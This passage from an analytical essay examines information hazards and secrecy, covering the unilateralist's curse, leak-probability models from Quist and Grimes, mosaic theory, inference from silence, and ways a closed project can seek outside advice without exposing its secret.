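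A holder can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Their decision to release matters only if all the others have decided against it, so they should estimate the value of release on the assumption that everyone else thinks it a mistake. In a standard version of the model, this means releasing only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two holders, or 1 when there are four. For the four holders described earlier, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of a wrongful release from about 50% to 9%, while a release with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. As Bostrom and colleagues admit, few people could do this calculation for a real secret, because the value of a release can seldom be expressed as a number. Even without the calculation, holders can correct in the right direction by requiring stronger grounds for release than they would if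 they alone held the secret.

Holders can instead keep their own opinion but leave the decision to somebody else. Even an arbitrary rule for choosing who decides would remove the group's bias, but deferring to a law, an established institution or a vote is more practical. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. If the holders cannot communicate, each can imagine a vote and release the information only if they expect most of the others to favour it. This works less well when people overestimate how many others agree with them.

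Most of these remedies require holders to consult each other, which can spread the hazard. Discussing the secret with people who already know it reveals nothing new, but a holder may not know who they are, and asking around reveals that a secret exists. Bringing in a newcomer is riskier. If the five holders tell a sixth person who is as fallible as they are, the chance of a wrongful release rises from 41% to 47%. The newcomer's advice would have to cut everyone's chance of error from 10% to about 8.4% to offset this. A good adviser might well manage that, especially if the holders need to describe only the likely harm and not the method, but five middling advisers probably would not.

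Critics doubt that the world needs more conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, adds Ignaz Semmelweis, Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman as people who did good by acting alone, and argues that fear, loyalty and punishment already discourage dissent. Bostrom and colleagues, who raise the Ellsberg case themselves, reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that an imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have supported him. A commenter on the post gives what seems a better answer, which is that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good, but many of the officials who kept quiet had taken part in what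 the papers exposed.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where no institution is ready to correct a mistake. It matters less for a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The chemist should usually send the drug on for further tests, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Publishing hazardous information is often more like the first kind of case, because no later stage can undo it.

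### The loss to defenders and to science

Keeping information secret may do more harm than good even if it never leaks, because the same information might have helped someone prevent the harm. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would have found the information without help, how many more people would work on a solution if they knew, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it would spread. These considerations favor disclosing software flaws. A programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet, so telling the public after a short delay usually helps defenders more than attackers.

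Publishing a weakness helps less with locks, which are harder to fix than software. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in master-key systems, where one key opens every door in a building. By his own account, the only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. In computer security, publishing would have prompted a repair, but a building's locks can't be updated over the internet. The case for secrecy is even clearer for nuclear weapons, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

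For AI research, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They argue this is because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe compare only harm from misuse with protection against it. They leave others to weigh economic growth, general scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, which are further reasons to publish.

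Secrecy can also slow the side that imposes it. The US Atomic Energy Commission admitted this in 1953 when it held back data on nuclear reactors. According to the FAS chapter, the commission accepted some slowdown in American work as long as unfriendly countries had to repeat the measurements themselves. The harm from withholding data is hard to estimate because the people who would have made good use of the data may never learn that it exists.

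Quist suggests borrowing standards of proof from the courts to handle the uncertainty. If disclosure could do severe damage, officials would release the information only if they were certain beyond reasonable doubt that the benefits outweighed the harm. For less serious matters, clear and convincing evidence or a bare balance of probabilities would be enough. This is sensible when the possible damage is extreme, but it strongly favors secrecy, since outsiders can rarely prove the value of research they have not been allowed to do.

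Müller (2006), in *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, tries to avoid weighing benefits against harms. He argues that if every use of some information would be wrong, then spreading it is wrong too, and gives the example of a way to kill all life on Earth at once. Few findings have only wrongful uses. Even in this example, someone might have to learn enough about the method to stop others from discovering it by accident.

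### The botulinum toxin

In 2013 the discoverers of a supposedly new botulinum toxin, "type H", withheld its genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. Scientific American reported that the journal planned to add the sequence once there was an effective antitoxin. The magazine contrasted this with the dispute two years earlier over the H5N1 bird flu papers, in which a government advisory board had recommended withholding details.

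Their decision about the sequence fits the case for withholding quite well, because they held back the most hazardous detail and set a condition for releasing it. But other laboratories could not work on the toxin without the bacterial strain. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked for the strain in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014, an agency spokesman told NPR (2014). Other botulinum experts said they had also tried to get it.

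CIDRAP News reported that when the CDC and the University of Wisconsin examined the toxin, they found that it was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. A CDC official said he did not think it posed a new threat. Harvard Medical School's *Uncovering Toxin X* later called the episode a false alarm, which is slightly too strong, because existing antitoxins work much less efficiently against the hybrid than against the standard toxins, according to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review of the field.

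In 2013 the discoverers could not have known how these tests would turn out, so the results do not show that withholding the sequence was foolish. Keeping the strain from government laboratories for so long is harder to defend. Those laboratories were among the defenders, and sending them a sample would have added little to the risk of a terrorist obtaining it. Because only one group held the strain, the unilateralist's curse did not apply, but that group's mistake also took longer to correct.

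### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, after discussing the danger privately, Adamala and 37 colleagues publicly warned against creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. They feared that such bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*, recommended that nobody create them unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

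The warning about mirror life created an obvious attention hazard, since anyone who wanted to do great harm could learn from it where to look. But the scientists thought that the ability to make mirror organisms was at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances, so nobody could use the warning soon. Some researchers, including members of the group, had already begun working towards mirror life for peaceful reasons, and others might have carried on unaware of the risk. The best available defence was for researchers and funders to stop, which they would do only if somebody explained the risk to them.

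The botulinum researchers could withhold a single detail while others looked for a treatment. Scientists in the field already knew the general idea of mirror life, but many of them had missed the danger. Silence would therefore have kept the warning from the people most likely to create the hazard.

Consulting in private first also gave the group a chance to find mistakes before the decision became irreversible. But the people consulted could have broken the news early, and a group that has spent months studying a danger may overrate it. The scientists cannot withdraw the warning now, and nobody can yet say whether it has interested anyone who would like to build such an organism.

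## How secrets leak through people, fragments and silence

The lock laboratory may decide that nobody outside should see its drawing, but any of the 100 people who work there could sell the method or mention it in a bar. Outsiders might also work out the method from the laboratory's purchases and visitors, or notice that its staff have stopped publishing on one kind of lock.

### Quist's model of disclosure

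Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, tried to put numbers on the risk from people. *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to his 1993 study of classification, estimates the chance that a secret will reach an adversary government by a given route. It multiplies seven terms:

$$P = k \times N \times C \times R \times D \times U \times A$$

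- *k* is a constant for the route, such as the chance that a message contains part of the secret by mistake.
- *N* is the number of people who know the secret.
- *C* is the number of supposedly harmless communications each of them makes in a year.
- *R* is the chance that a reviewer misses the mistake.
- *D* is the number of copies of each communication.
- *U* is the chance that an unauthorised person receives it.
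- *A* is the chance that this person passes the secret to an adversary.

Suppose the laboratory's 100 members each send out five reports a year that they believe to be harmless, 500 in total. If one report in 10,000 contains part of the secret, the expected number of bad reports is 0.05 a year. A reviewer who misses one mistake in 100 cuts this to 0.0005. If each report has 1,000 copies, all going to outsiders, and one reader in 100,000 is a spy, the risk is one in 200,000 a year. But spies may seek out the laboratory's staff and writings. For people whom spies target in this way, Quist raises the chance that a given reader is a spy to as much as one in 100, which raises the risk to one in 200.

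He applies the formula to five routes, with these rough values:

| Route | *k* | *R* | *U* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member deliberately gives the secret to an adversary | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A member lets it slip in writing to an outsider | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² | 1 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² |
| A member lets it slip in speech to an outsider | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 1 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² |
| An outsider sees a careless document meant for a colleague | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² to 1 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ |
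| An outsider overhears colleagues talking | 10⁻² | 1 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² |

The figure for deliberate disclosure, one person in 100,000, comes from the number of cleared Americans publicly reported as spies in recent decades. Most of the other values are his own judgement. The lowest value of *R* assumes that two reviewers check each document, one of whom misses 1% of mistakes and the other 0.1%. Multiplying these rates assumes that the reviewers miss mistakes independently.

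Quist thinks people are most careless with colleagues. They watch their words with strangers, but two members of a project who meet on a train expect to talk about work. Few people can discuss a secret indirectly without giving some of it away. Codes and hints may not help. Quist quotes a 1959 bulletin from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which warned that obscure language might confuse the intended reader more than a clever spy. He also cites a 1988 newspaper report that Japanese companies posted people with tape recorders on commuter trains to pick up careless conversations.

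If every pair among the laboratory's 100 people had one conversation a year that outsiders might overhear, and one conversation in 100 included a slip, the 4,950 conversations would produce about 50 slips. The total risk is about five in a billion using Quist's lowest values, for a works canteen where nearly everyone has a clearance, and about 5% using his highest, for a bar that spies frequent. The higher figure is fifty times the risk that one of the 100 is a traitor.

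This range is too wide for the laboratory to judge from the formula how safe its secret is. Quist says his constants may be accurate to within a factor of 10, and errors in several terms multiply. The formula also adds up individual risks, which works only while they are small. For 100,000 people, it would give a 100% chance of a deliberate leak, when the chance at that rate is 63%. Quist trusts the relative values more, as a guide to where security staff should focus their effort. He concludes that they should warn people about careless talk.

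### Pairs and compartments

Most of the risks in the model grow in proportion to the number of people who know the secret. The risk from overheard conversation grows faster because it depends on the number of pairs of people, which is *N*(*N* − 1)/2 for *N* people. Ten times as many people make about a hundred times as many pairs. With only one person there are no pairs, which Quist notes is consistent with Benjamin Franklin's remark that three can keep a secret if two of them are dead.

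Compartments reduce the number of pairs. If a project divides its people into *G* equal groups that never meet, Quist gives the number of possible pairs as

$$I = \frac{N(N-1)}{2G}$$

For the laboratory's five groups of 20, the formula gives 990 pairs, which is an approximation. Each group has 190 pairs, so the exact total is 950, or *N*(*N* − *G*)/2*G*. The error is small when the groups are large, but if everybody works alone, the formula still gives almost half a pair per person even though there are no pairs.

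If the laboratory then lets one member of each group talk to one member of every other group, it adds ten pairs, one for each pairing of the five groups. The total is 960, still 81% fewer than the 4,950 pairs possible when all 100 people can talk to each other.

By this count, links between compartments add almost no risk. But the count gives every pair the same weight. Two people at the same bench may talk mostly about football, while a liaison pair meets to exchange what each group most needs from the other, so the ten liaison pairs may exchange the most valuable facts in the laboratory. Quist's model also has no term for liaisons repeating what they hear to their 19 colleagues. A fact stays among 20 people in a sealed group, but if each group uses the same liaison for all its links, the fact can reach all 100 people through chains of three conversations.

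Compartments also protect less against spies than against gossip. If all five groups know how to defeat the lock, the laboratory has 100 possible traitors however it divides them. Dividing them helps against spies only if each group knows a different part of the secret, so that a traitor can reveal less. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American wartime bomb project, used compartments for this reason. Quist gives a separate reason, which is that they reduce the number of careless conversations.

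Even without formal compartments, someone on a project of 10,000 people probably talks to a few hundred of them at most. Compartments therefore prevent fewer conversations than the formula implies, and Quist suggests capping *N* at about 100 when counting pairs.

Quist wanted to use these estimates to decide when a secret was no longer worth protecting. Officials could count the people who had learned it, or the person-years for which they had known it, and review its status once the total passed a limit. He suggests 1,000 people as a possible limit for Top Secret information. According to an official he cites, when an agency asks the US Department of Justice to investigate a leak, the department often begins by asking how many people had access. If the answer is several hundred, it will probably not investigate, because there are too many people to question.

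### Leak rates from exposed secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, took leak rates from real cases. He wanted to show that certain popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would need too many people to stay secret. His model gives each person who knows a secret the same small chance *p* of exposing it in any year, by accident or on purpose. If *N* people know it, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

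$$L = 1-e^{-t\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]}$$

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of *N* people lets the secret out in a given year, and it has the same form as the unilateralist's curse. Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals by assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years kept | Estimated *p* |
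|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee study, which denied syphilis patients penicillin | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unreliable forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

At these rates, the lock laboratory's 100 people would together have between a 0.02% and a 1.2% chance of exposing the method during the six-month repair. The difference matters more for secrets that must be kept longer. To keep the chance of exposure below 5% for five years, a project could include about 2,500 people at the lowest rate but only 42 at the highest.

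The headcounts are the weakest part of the estimate. The figure of 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) objects that only hundreds or even tens of people may have known. If 300 people knew, *p* would be a hundred times higher. Grimes chose large headcounts because they make people look better at keeping secrets, which favours the theories he was attacking. Robbins also points out that the sample contains only secrets that came out, which could make *p* too high. Grimes accepts that this is possible but thinks his large headcounts outweigh it, which nobody can check without a list of secrets that are still safe.

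The paper also contained a mathematical error. For groups whose members die off, Grimes calculated the risk as if the group had always been as small as it was at the end. The calculated chance that a secret had already come out therefore fell as people died, which is impossible. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, identified the error and noted that the results for groups of fixed size still held. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year, so the chance of exposure can now only rise. The estimates for the laboratory assume a fixed group, so the error does not affect them.

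Quist's figure for spies, 10⁻⁵, lies between Grimes's lowest and highest rates, but this does not confirm either estimate, because Quist gives no time period and Grimes's rates are per year. Quist also counted people who secretly help a foreign government, while Grimes counted exposures to the public. The people who exposed the three secrets Grimes studied were objecting to what they saw as wrongdoing. The lock designers have less reason to go to a newspaper, unless they come to think the laboratory is taking too long to warn people.

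Past leak rates may also underestimate present ones. Swire (2015), in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, argues that secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more now often come out much sooner. In a preview of the paper for the website Just Security, he attributes this to cheaper computing, the attitudes of technical staff and changes in how agencies spy. In 1971 Ellsberg needed a newspaper to publish the Pentagon Papers, whereas a leaker can now put files online without one. Intelligence agencies depend on information technologists, many of whom distrust secrecy. Swire sat on a panel that reviewed American surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks, and nobody he spoke to in the intelligence agencies called Snowden a whistleblower. A leader at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90% of its employees would. Contractors looking for work also give away secrets by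 listing the names of classified programmes on their LinkedIn profiles.

Grimes's formula shows how much such changes could matter. With 100 people and his highest rate, a secret has an even chance of lasting about 29 years. If each person became five times as likely to leak, this would fall to six years. Swire gives examples of faster exposure but no measured half-life, and his evidence also omits well-kept secrets. In one of his main examples, hackers stole personnel records on 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. Grimes's model leaves out discovery by outsiders, so a project that relied on his rates would underestimate its risk even if all its members kept quiet.

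### Harmless fragments

An outsider can sometimes learn a secret from facts that nobody tried to hide. *Classification of Associations of Information*, a chapter of Quist's study, describes how this happens. A standard component that anyone can buy is not secret, but its delivery to a factory that makes only one secret device reveals what goes into the device. The same delivery to a factory with many products reveals much less. An expert who has spent a career on one narrow subject can reveal a site's interest in that subject just by signing the visitors' book, so some visitors to secret sites have travelled under assumed names. A report can become sensitive because a certain manager's name is on its distribution list. Even pollution records may need checking before release, since they can link a chemical to a secret process.

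Suppose there are 1,000 models of lock, and a thief wants to know which one a laboratory has defeated. An invoice shows that the laboratory ordered an alloy found in one model in ten, which leaves 100. A visitor to the laboratory specialises in a mechanism that one model in ten uses, which leaves ten. If a job advertisement narrows the field by another factor of ten, one model is left. Each fact alone would have left the thief with 100 candidates, and whoever released it could reasonably have called it harmless. The facts would narrow the field less if they overlapped, for example if most locks with that mechanism also used that alloy.

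American classification officers have disagreed about what to do with such fragments. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, also by Quist, argues that a mere collection of unclassified facts should be unclassified, because an adversary can collect them too. If the whole reveals a secret, somebody made a mistake by releasing all the parts. The underlying rule, which he calls the keystone principle, is that nobody may divide a secret into pieces that are all public. In the example, the laboratory could withhold the invoice so that the thief would still have ten models to choose from.

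To apply the rule, officials have to assume that every reader is an expert who knows everything already released, which is a lot to expect of someone clearing an invoice. It can also be unclear how much can be released. Quist imagines a case where the location of one missile silo is public but the locations of all 500 are secret, and asks whether a list of 23, or of 499, would be secret.

One of his supporting arguments is less convincing. He reasons that an unclassified fact does no damage by definition, so the damage from any number of them still adds up to zero. But damage from fragments isn't additive, since the third document in the lock example is far more damaging when the thief has the other two. The 1992 issue of the National Classification Management Society's *Viewpoints* that published a version of Quist's chapter also carried an article based on the opposite premise, that several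 unclassified facts together could reveal classified information.

The order of facts can also be informative. Quist describes a 1978 case in which someone asked the US National Security Council for the unclassified titles of its policy memoranda. The council had arranged the titles by date, and officials argued that a foreign analyst could use the list to see how the government reacted to world events. The court let the council withhold the list, but did not rule out a later request for the same titles in scrambled order.

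American government lawyers call this kind of reasoning the mosaic theory. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, compared a piece of intelligence to a jigsaw piece, which may help place other pieces even if it looks unimportant. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers this uncontroversial as a fact, but says that it usually appears as an argument. David Pozen, then a law student, thought the theory was by nature especially prone to abuse, according to *Sum of Its Parts*, a WNYC Studios radio report on his work. An official can say of any record that an adversary may hold the missing pieces, and a judge who has not seen those pieces can hardly disagree. Courts could reasonably ask officials to explain, in private if necessary, which secret the record would help reveal and how.

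Fragments are also easier to combine than they used to be. Amateur astronomers around the world pool their observations to track spy satellites, and Swire says outsiders have uncovered drone strikes and secret CIA prisoner flights in similar ways. A laboratory now has to consider anyone with a search engine and some spare time, not just a few professional analysts.

### What silence reveals

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger, and they reported it in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he saw that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, along with the names of the leading physicists who used to write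 them. American physicists had begun withholding such papers in 1940. Flyorov concluded that the work had become secret because the Americans were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

He could have inferred little from a few missing papers, since journals reject papers and physicists move on to other subjects. But fission was one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and physicists everywhere were very unlikely to have lost interest in it at the same time, so secrecy was a much better explanation for the gap.

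It is hard to say how much the letter achieved. The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, but its spies had already reported on British plans for a bomb, so it did not depend on Flyorov's reasoning. Still, he had worked out from the lack of published research that a secret project probably existed, without learning anything about how to build a bomb. In Bostrom's terms, the silence was a signaling hazard that conveyed an idea hazard.

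Flyorov's inference shows why a secrecy rule sometimes has to cover harmless work. If the journals had dropped only the papers most useful for a bomb, readers could have worked out from the remaining fission papers which measurements were missing. Withholding the harmless papers too hides which part of the subject matters, but readers can still tell that the subject is important. To conceal that too, the same physicists would have had to keep publishing harmless fission papers at about their usual rate, which would have taken time from the secret work and risked a slip in every paper.

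The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar problem with its production records. A single shipping record showed too small a quantity to matter, but enough records together would show total output. Quist quotes the Commission's 1959 instruction to classify enough of them that nobody could work out the total from the rest. The rule kept some records secret that would have been harmless on their own.

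Suppose people regularly ask the lock laboratory about 20 models, and it says that 19 are sound but refuses to discuss the twentieth. Its refusal identifies the weak model as clearly as an answer would. If it also refuses to discuss nine of the sound models, a thief has only a one in ten chance of guessing the weak one.

A laboratory that hides a weak lock model by also refusing to discuss nine sound ones has to keep the same nine. If it chose a new nine at random each month, the weak model would eventually be the only one it had refused to discuss every month. On average, about four sound models would still be under suspicion along with the weak one after two months, and only about one after four months. The laboratory also needs to have refused some questions before it found the weakness, because suddenly starting to refuse them would show that it had found something. Owners of the nine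 sound models get no answer either, and some will pay to replace their locks needlessly.

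## What a closed project needs from outside and what its questions reveal

The lock laboratory can refuse to answer questions about its ten chosen models, but it has to ask some to finish the repair. Suppose its designers want to replace a steel pin with one half a millimetre thicker. They need to know whether the thicker pin would still slide at −20 °C, and only the makers have tested the lock in such cold. If the designers ask them, they will reveal the model, the part and the repair, and an engineer who knows the lock could probably work out the rest.

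### What the outsider has to learn

Some outsiders can help a closed project without knowing that it exists, while others can help only if they know nearly everything about it.

| What the project needs | What the outsider has to learn | Example from the lock laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Published facts | Nothing, unless somebody records who reads them | The industry's standard for cold-weather tests |
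| Specialist advice | The technical problem, though not always its purpose | Whether a thicker pin slides at −20 °C |
| Criticism of the reasoning | The reasoning, usually with the secret in it | Whether the repair leaves another way in |
| Parts and services | A specification, a quantity and an address | 200 pins in an unusual alloy |
| Whether others are doing the same work | Enough about the work to recognise it | Whether a maker is already redesigning the pin |
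| Rivals' progress | Nothing, unless they notice that somebody is watching | Whether another laboratory has found the method |
| Warnings of accidents | What could go wrong, and often why | Whether trial locks have jammed |

Of the kinds of outside help a closed project needs, criticism requires it to reveal the most. A critic can find mistakes only in reasoning they can see, and the laboratory cannot explain why its repair is complete without explaining how to defeat the lock. If the designers leave that out, the critic can check little beyond their arithmetic.

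A secret project has difficulty getting warnings of accidents because it must first tell people what might go wrong. A locksmith who does not know that the new pin might jam will blame a stuck door on the weather and report nothing. For the same reason, the wartime bomb project had to let Richard Feynman explain the dangers of uranium to staff at its Oak Ridge plant.

### What a question reveals

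A question reveals that the asker lacks the answer and thinks it worth having. During the Second World War, British intelligence caught German spies in Britain and used some of them as double agents while the Germans still believed they were loyal. One aim was to get evidence of German plans from the questions the Germans sent these agents, according to *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972), an official report written in 1945.

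A spy with the cover name Summer, who landed by parachute in September 1940, had instructions to report on air raid damage in Birmingham. Anyone who knew of these instructions could infer from them alone that the Germans were unsure what their raids on the city had achieved. The Germans generally gave parachutists about £200, from which Masterman concluded that they expected each man to support himself for only a month or two, until the invasion.

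The British also wanted to influence German plans through the answers they sent back. A network run by another double agent, Snow, supplied the Germans with information for forging British identity documents. The Germans used it to equip new spies, whose documents helped the British recognise them. Similarly, a thief who posed as an engineer could tell the laboratory that a useless repair would work.

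An honest engineer has less reason than an enemy to study each question, but a series of questions can still narrow the possibilities, just as the laboratory's invoice, visitor and job advertisement did. If the lock has 64 parts, and each question makes sense for only half of the remaining parts, six questions leave only one. The order of the questions can also reveal what the designers have tried. If they ask twice about springs, then move on to pins and never mention springs again, the engineer can guess that a repair with a new spring failed.

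### Arrow's paradox

Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a paradox in the market for information. Buyers do not know what information is worth to them until they have it, and once they have it they no longer need to pay. They may therefore offer the average value of similar information in the past, which is too little for the best and too much for the worst. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces the problem to the buyer's inability to forget. If buyers who declined to pay could reliably forget all they had seen, sellers could safely show them everything. Since they cannot, sellers have to hide the information or rely on the law and a mediator.

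A secret project faces the paradox when it looks for advice. The engineer cannot say whether their experience is relevant until they know the problem, so a failed consultation reveals as much as a successful one. If one engineer in four can answer the question about the pin, and the laboratory has to explain the whole method to each before finding out, it will tell four people on average to get one answer.

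Arrow notes that there would be no paradox if sellers could keep full property rights in the use of their information, but he doubts that any law could achieve this, because using information productively reveals at least part of it. Property rights help even less when the information is hazardous, because the usual legal remedies protect the seller's income. A patent publishes the invention, and a court can fine an engineer for talking but can't undo the disclosure.

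Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose a technical remedy for inventors who need investors. Each side delegates its decisions to an AI agent inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents outsiders cannot read. The agents inspect the invention and negotiate. According to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the hardware releases the details and the commitment to pay together if the agents agree, and the buyer does not see the raw data during the negotiation. Because real agents make mistakes, Stephenson and colleagues add caps on what the buyer's agent may spend and thresholds for accepting a deal. In their economic model, these safeguards preserve most of the benefit.

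The scheme depends on hardware that nobody can tamper with. If the scheme worked, the laboratory could find out which engineers had relevant experience without telling the others anything. But the engineer it chose as an adviser would still learn as much as before.

### Asking with less exposure

The laboratory can start by reading. It could buy every maker's catalogues and manuals for the past 20 years and study them in private. Searching online is riskier, because whoever runs the search engine sees the query. American patent examiners face this problem when they check whether an invention is new while the application is still secret. USPTO's *904.02(c) Internet Searching* (2022), part of the patent office's manual, forbids searches over insecure connections that could disclose proprietary information about a specific unpublished application. The law firm Sterne Kessler quotes the related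 rules, under which examiners may search for the general state of the art and must document their search strategies. Reading won't help if nobody has published the answer, and the makers have little reason to publish the results of their cold tests, especially the failures.

The designers could also ask a more abstract question that doesn't name the lock. For example, they could ask a metallurgist how the gap between a steel pin and a brass housing changes when the temperature falls from 20 °C to −20 °C. Brass shrinks slightly more than steel, so for a pin 5 millimetres across, the gap narrows by a little over a thousandth of a millimetre, and the metallurgist would answer that this hardly matters. But the real lock may jam because its grease thickens in the cold, which the makers' engineer would have mentioned at once if the designers had named the model. An abstract question gets an answer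 to the problem as the asker describes it, and the asker may have misunderstood the problem.

In *If you’re not an expert in a field that has inforisks*, a forum user called more better asked where to take a question that might itself be hazardous. One reply suggested starting with very vague questions in public and narrowing them step by step until somebody answered or an expert urged caution. This gives experts a chance to intervene, but a malicious reader can follow the same steps, and a warning would show which question was dangerous. Other replies recommended talking privately to an experienced person who is careful with such information. One of them, from someone who works on biosecurity at a grant-making organisation, asked people to leave sensitive details out of the first message. Asking privately seems the better advice, though another reply pointed out that it does not scale well.

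The designers could also split the question. They could ask the metallurgist about the alloy, a lubricant company about grease in the cold, and a locksmith about how tightly pins usually fit, and none of them would know which lock the others were discussing. But if the pin jams only when a tight fit and thick grease occur together, each adviser may honestly report no problem. The designers would have to notice the combination themselves, and they went to outsiders because they lacked the experience to do so. Splitting also fails if the advisers compare notes, which is a real risk in a small trade.

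The designers could instead hide the real question among decoys, for example by asking the makers for cold tests of ten parts. This works like refusing to discuss nine sound models, but only if the engineer thinks all ten parts are equally likely to be the weak one. An experienced engineer may already distrust the pin. If they think the pin is nine times as likely as each decoy to be the weak part, they would give it a 9/(9 + 9), or 50%, chance. The makers also have to run nine needless tests, and the laboratory has to show the same interest in every result. If it asks for further details only about the pin, it reveals the real question.

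Private information retrieval is a family of cryptographic methods for looking up a record in a database without revealing which record it is. The simplest method is to download the whole database. With a single server, no other method can hide the choice perfectly, but it can be done with less data transfer if two servers hold copies and do not cooperate. Suppose the laboratory wants record 7. It picks a random set of records and asks one server to add them together bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. It asks the other server to do the same for that set with record 7 added, or removed if it was already there. When the laboratory adds the two replies, every other record in the sets appears twice and cancels out, leaving record 7. Each server sees only a random set, but if the servers compare their sets, they will find that record 7 is the only difference.

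*A Unified Framework for Constructing Information-Theoretic Private Information Retrieval* (2025) covers methods for larger numbers of servers, in which the choice stays hidden as long as no more than a set number of them collude. It also lists uses for private retrieval, such as finding contacts in a messaging service and checking blocklists. Other methods need only one server and disguise the request so that decoding it would take the server an impractical amount of computation. Ordinary websites do not run special software for private retrieval, so *SPIDER* (2026) presents a method that works with an unmodified server. The user has to download several entries for each one they want, and at web traffic volumes even small overheads per request add up.

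The lock laboratory would gain little from any of these methods because they retrieve existing records, and nobody has tested the thicker pin. If one company ran both servers, it could compare their logs. The makers would still know that the laboratory was consulting their test records, even if they could not tell which ones.

Finally, the laboratory can bring in an engineer and explain everything. The engineer can then answer the question the designers should have asked, and joining for the last two months of the repair adds only two person-months of exposure. But the engineer's colleagues will notice that the company's expert on one model has taken leave, just as Flyorov noticed which physicists had stopped publishing. The engineer also takes the method back to their old job, and may be less useful as a critic after two months of sharing the designers' assumptions. For the pin, the laboratory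 would probably do best to read what it can, ask the lubricant company a general question about grease in the cold, and bring in one engineer near the end.

### Finding out whether others are doing the same work

A project that asks whether anyone else is working on its problem has to describe the problem, which may give other people the idea. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a 2022 forum post by an independent AI safety researcher who writes as porby, describes this difficulty in AI alignment. One of porby's hypothetical researchers wants to start a project that touches on an obscure way to make AI systems more capable. They can't find any related alignment work, but it may exist unpublished. Asking in public may draw attention to the method, and they don't know anyone well enough to ask in private. A second researcher has found a trick that makes training much faster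 and wants to tell somebody, in case it matters for safety. A third works for a large company that has no use for a finding about alignment but won't release it because it might hint at future products.

Porby proposed a central hub where anyone could easily submit questions, papers, data or code, but few people could read them. Each item would have its own access requirements, and only a handful of people would see the most sensitive items. Since researchers could not search for work they were not allowed to read, some of the readers would have to monitor submissions and tell people when their projects overlapped. Contracts would bind the readers to secrecy, although a company might then treat these readers as legally tainted and keep them away from its own research. Permissions would also have to reflect which organisations compete with each other.

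Porby then consulted about a dozen people in the field. They thought the hub might be useful if it became widely used, but it did not solve a problem that any of them had, and none of them was enthusiastic about coordinating it. Porby also expected that people in large organisations would submit only what they would have published anyway, and concluded that the proposal did not fill the gap well. A commenter objected that duplicated work is a problem for the field as a whole, so individual researchers may not feel it as their own. The objection is reasonable, and a dozen informal replies are weak evidence, but the hub would still need a few trusted and well-informed people to spend their time reading submissions.

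If two projects only want to know whether their work overlaps, they may not need a person to read it. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method for comparing two lists, reveals only the entries that appear on both. It would work for lists of lock models but not for research ideas that each side describes in its own words.

### Knowing how far rivals have got

Most of the information a project seeks from outside makes its work safer or better, but information about rivals can make the work more dangerous. Suppose two laboratories are competing to supply the repaired pin, and the first to finish will have its design fitted in every door. If one learns that the other is a week behind, it may skip the winter tests to stay ahead.

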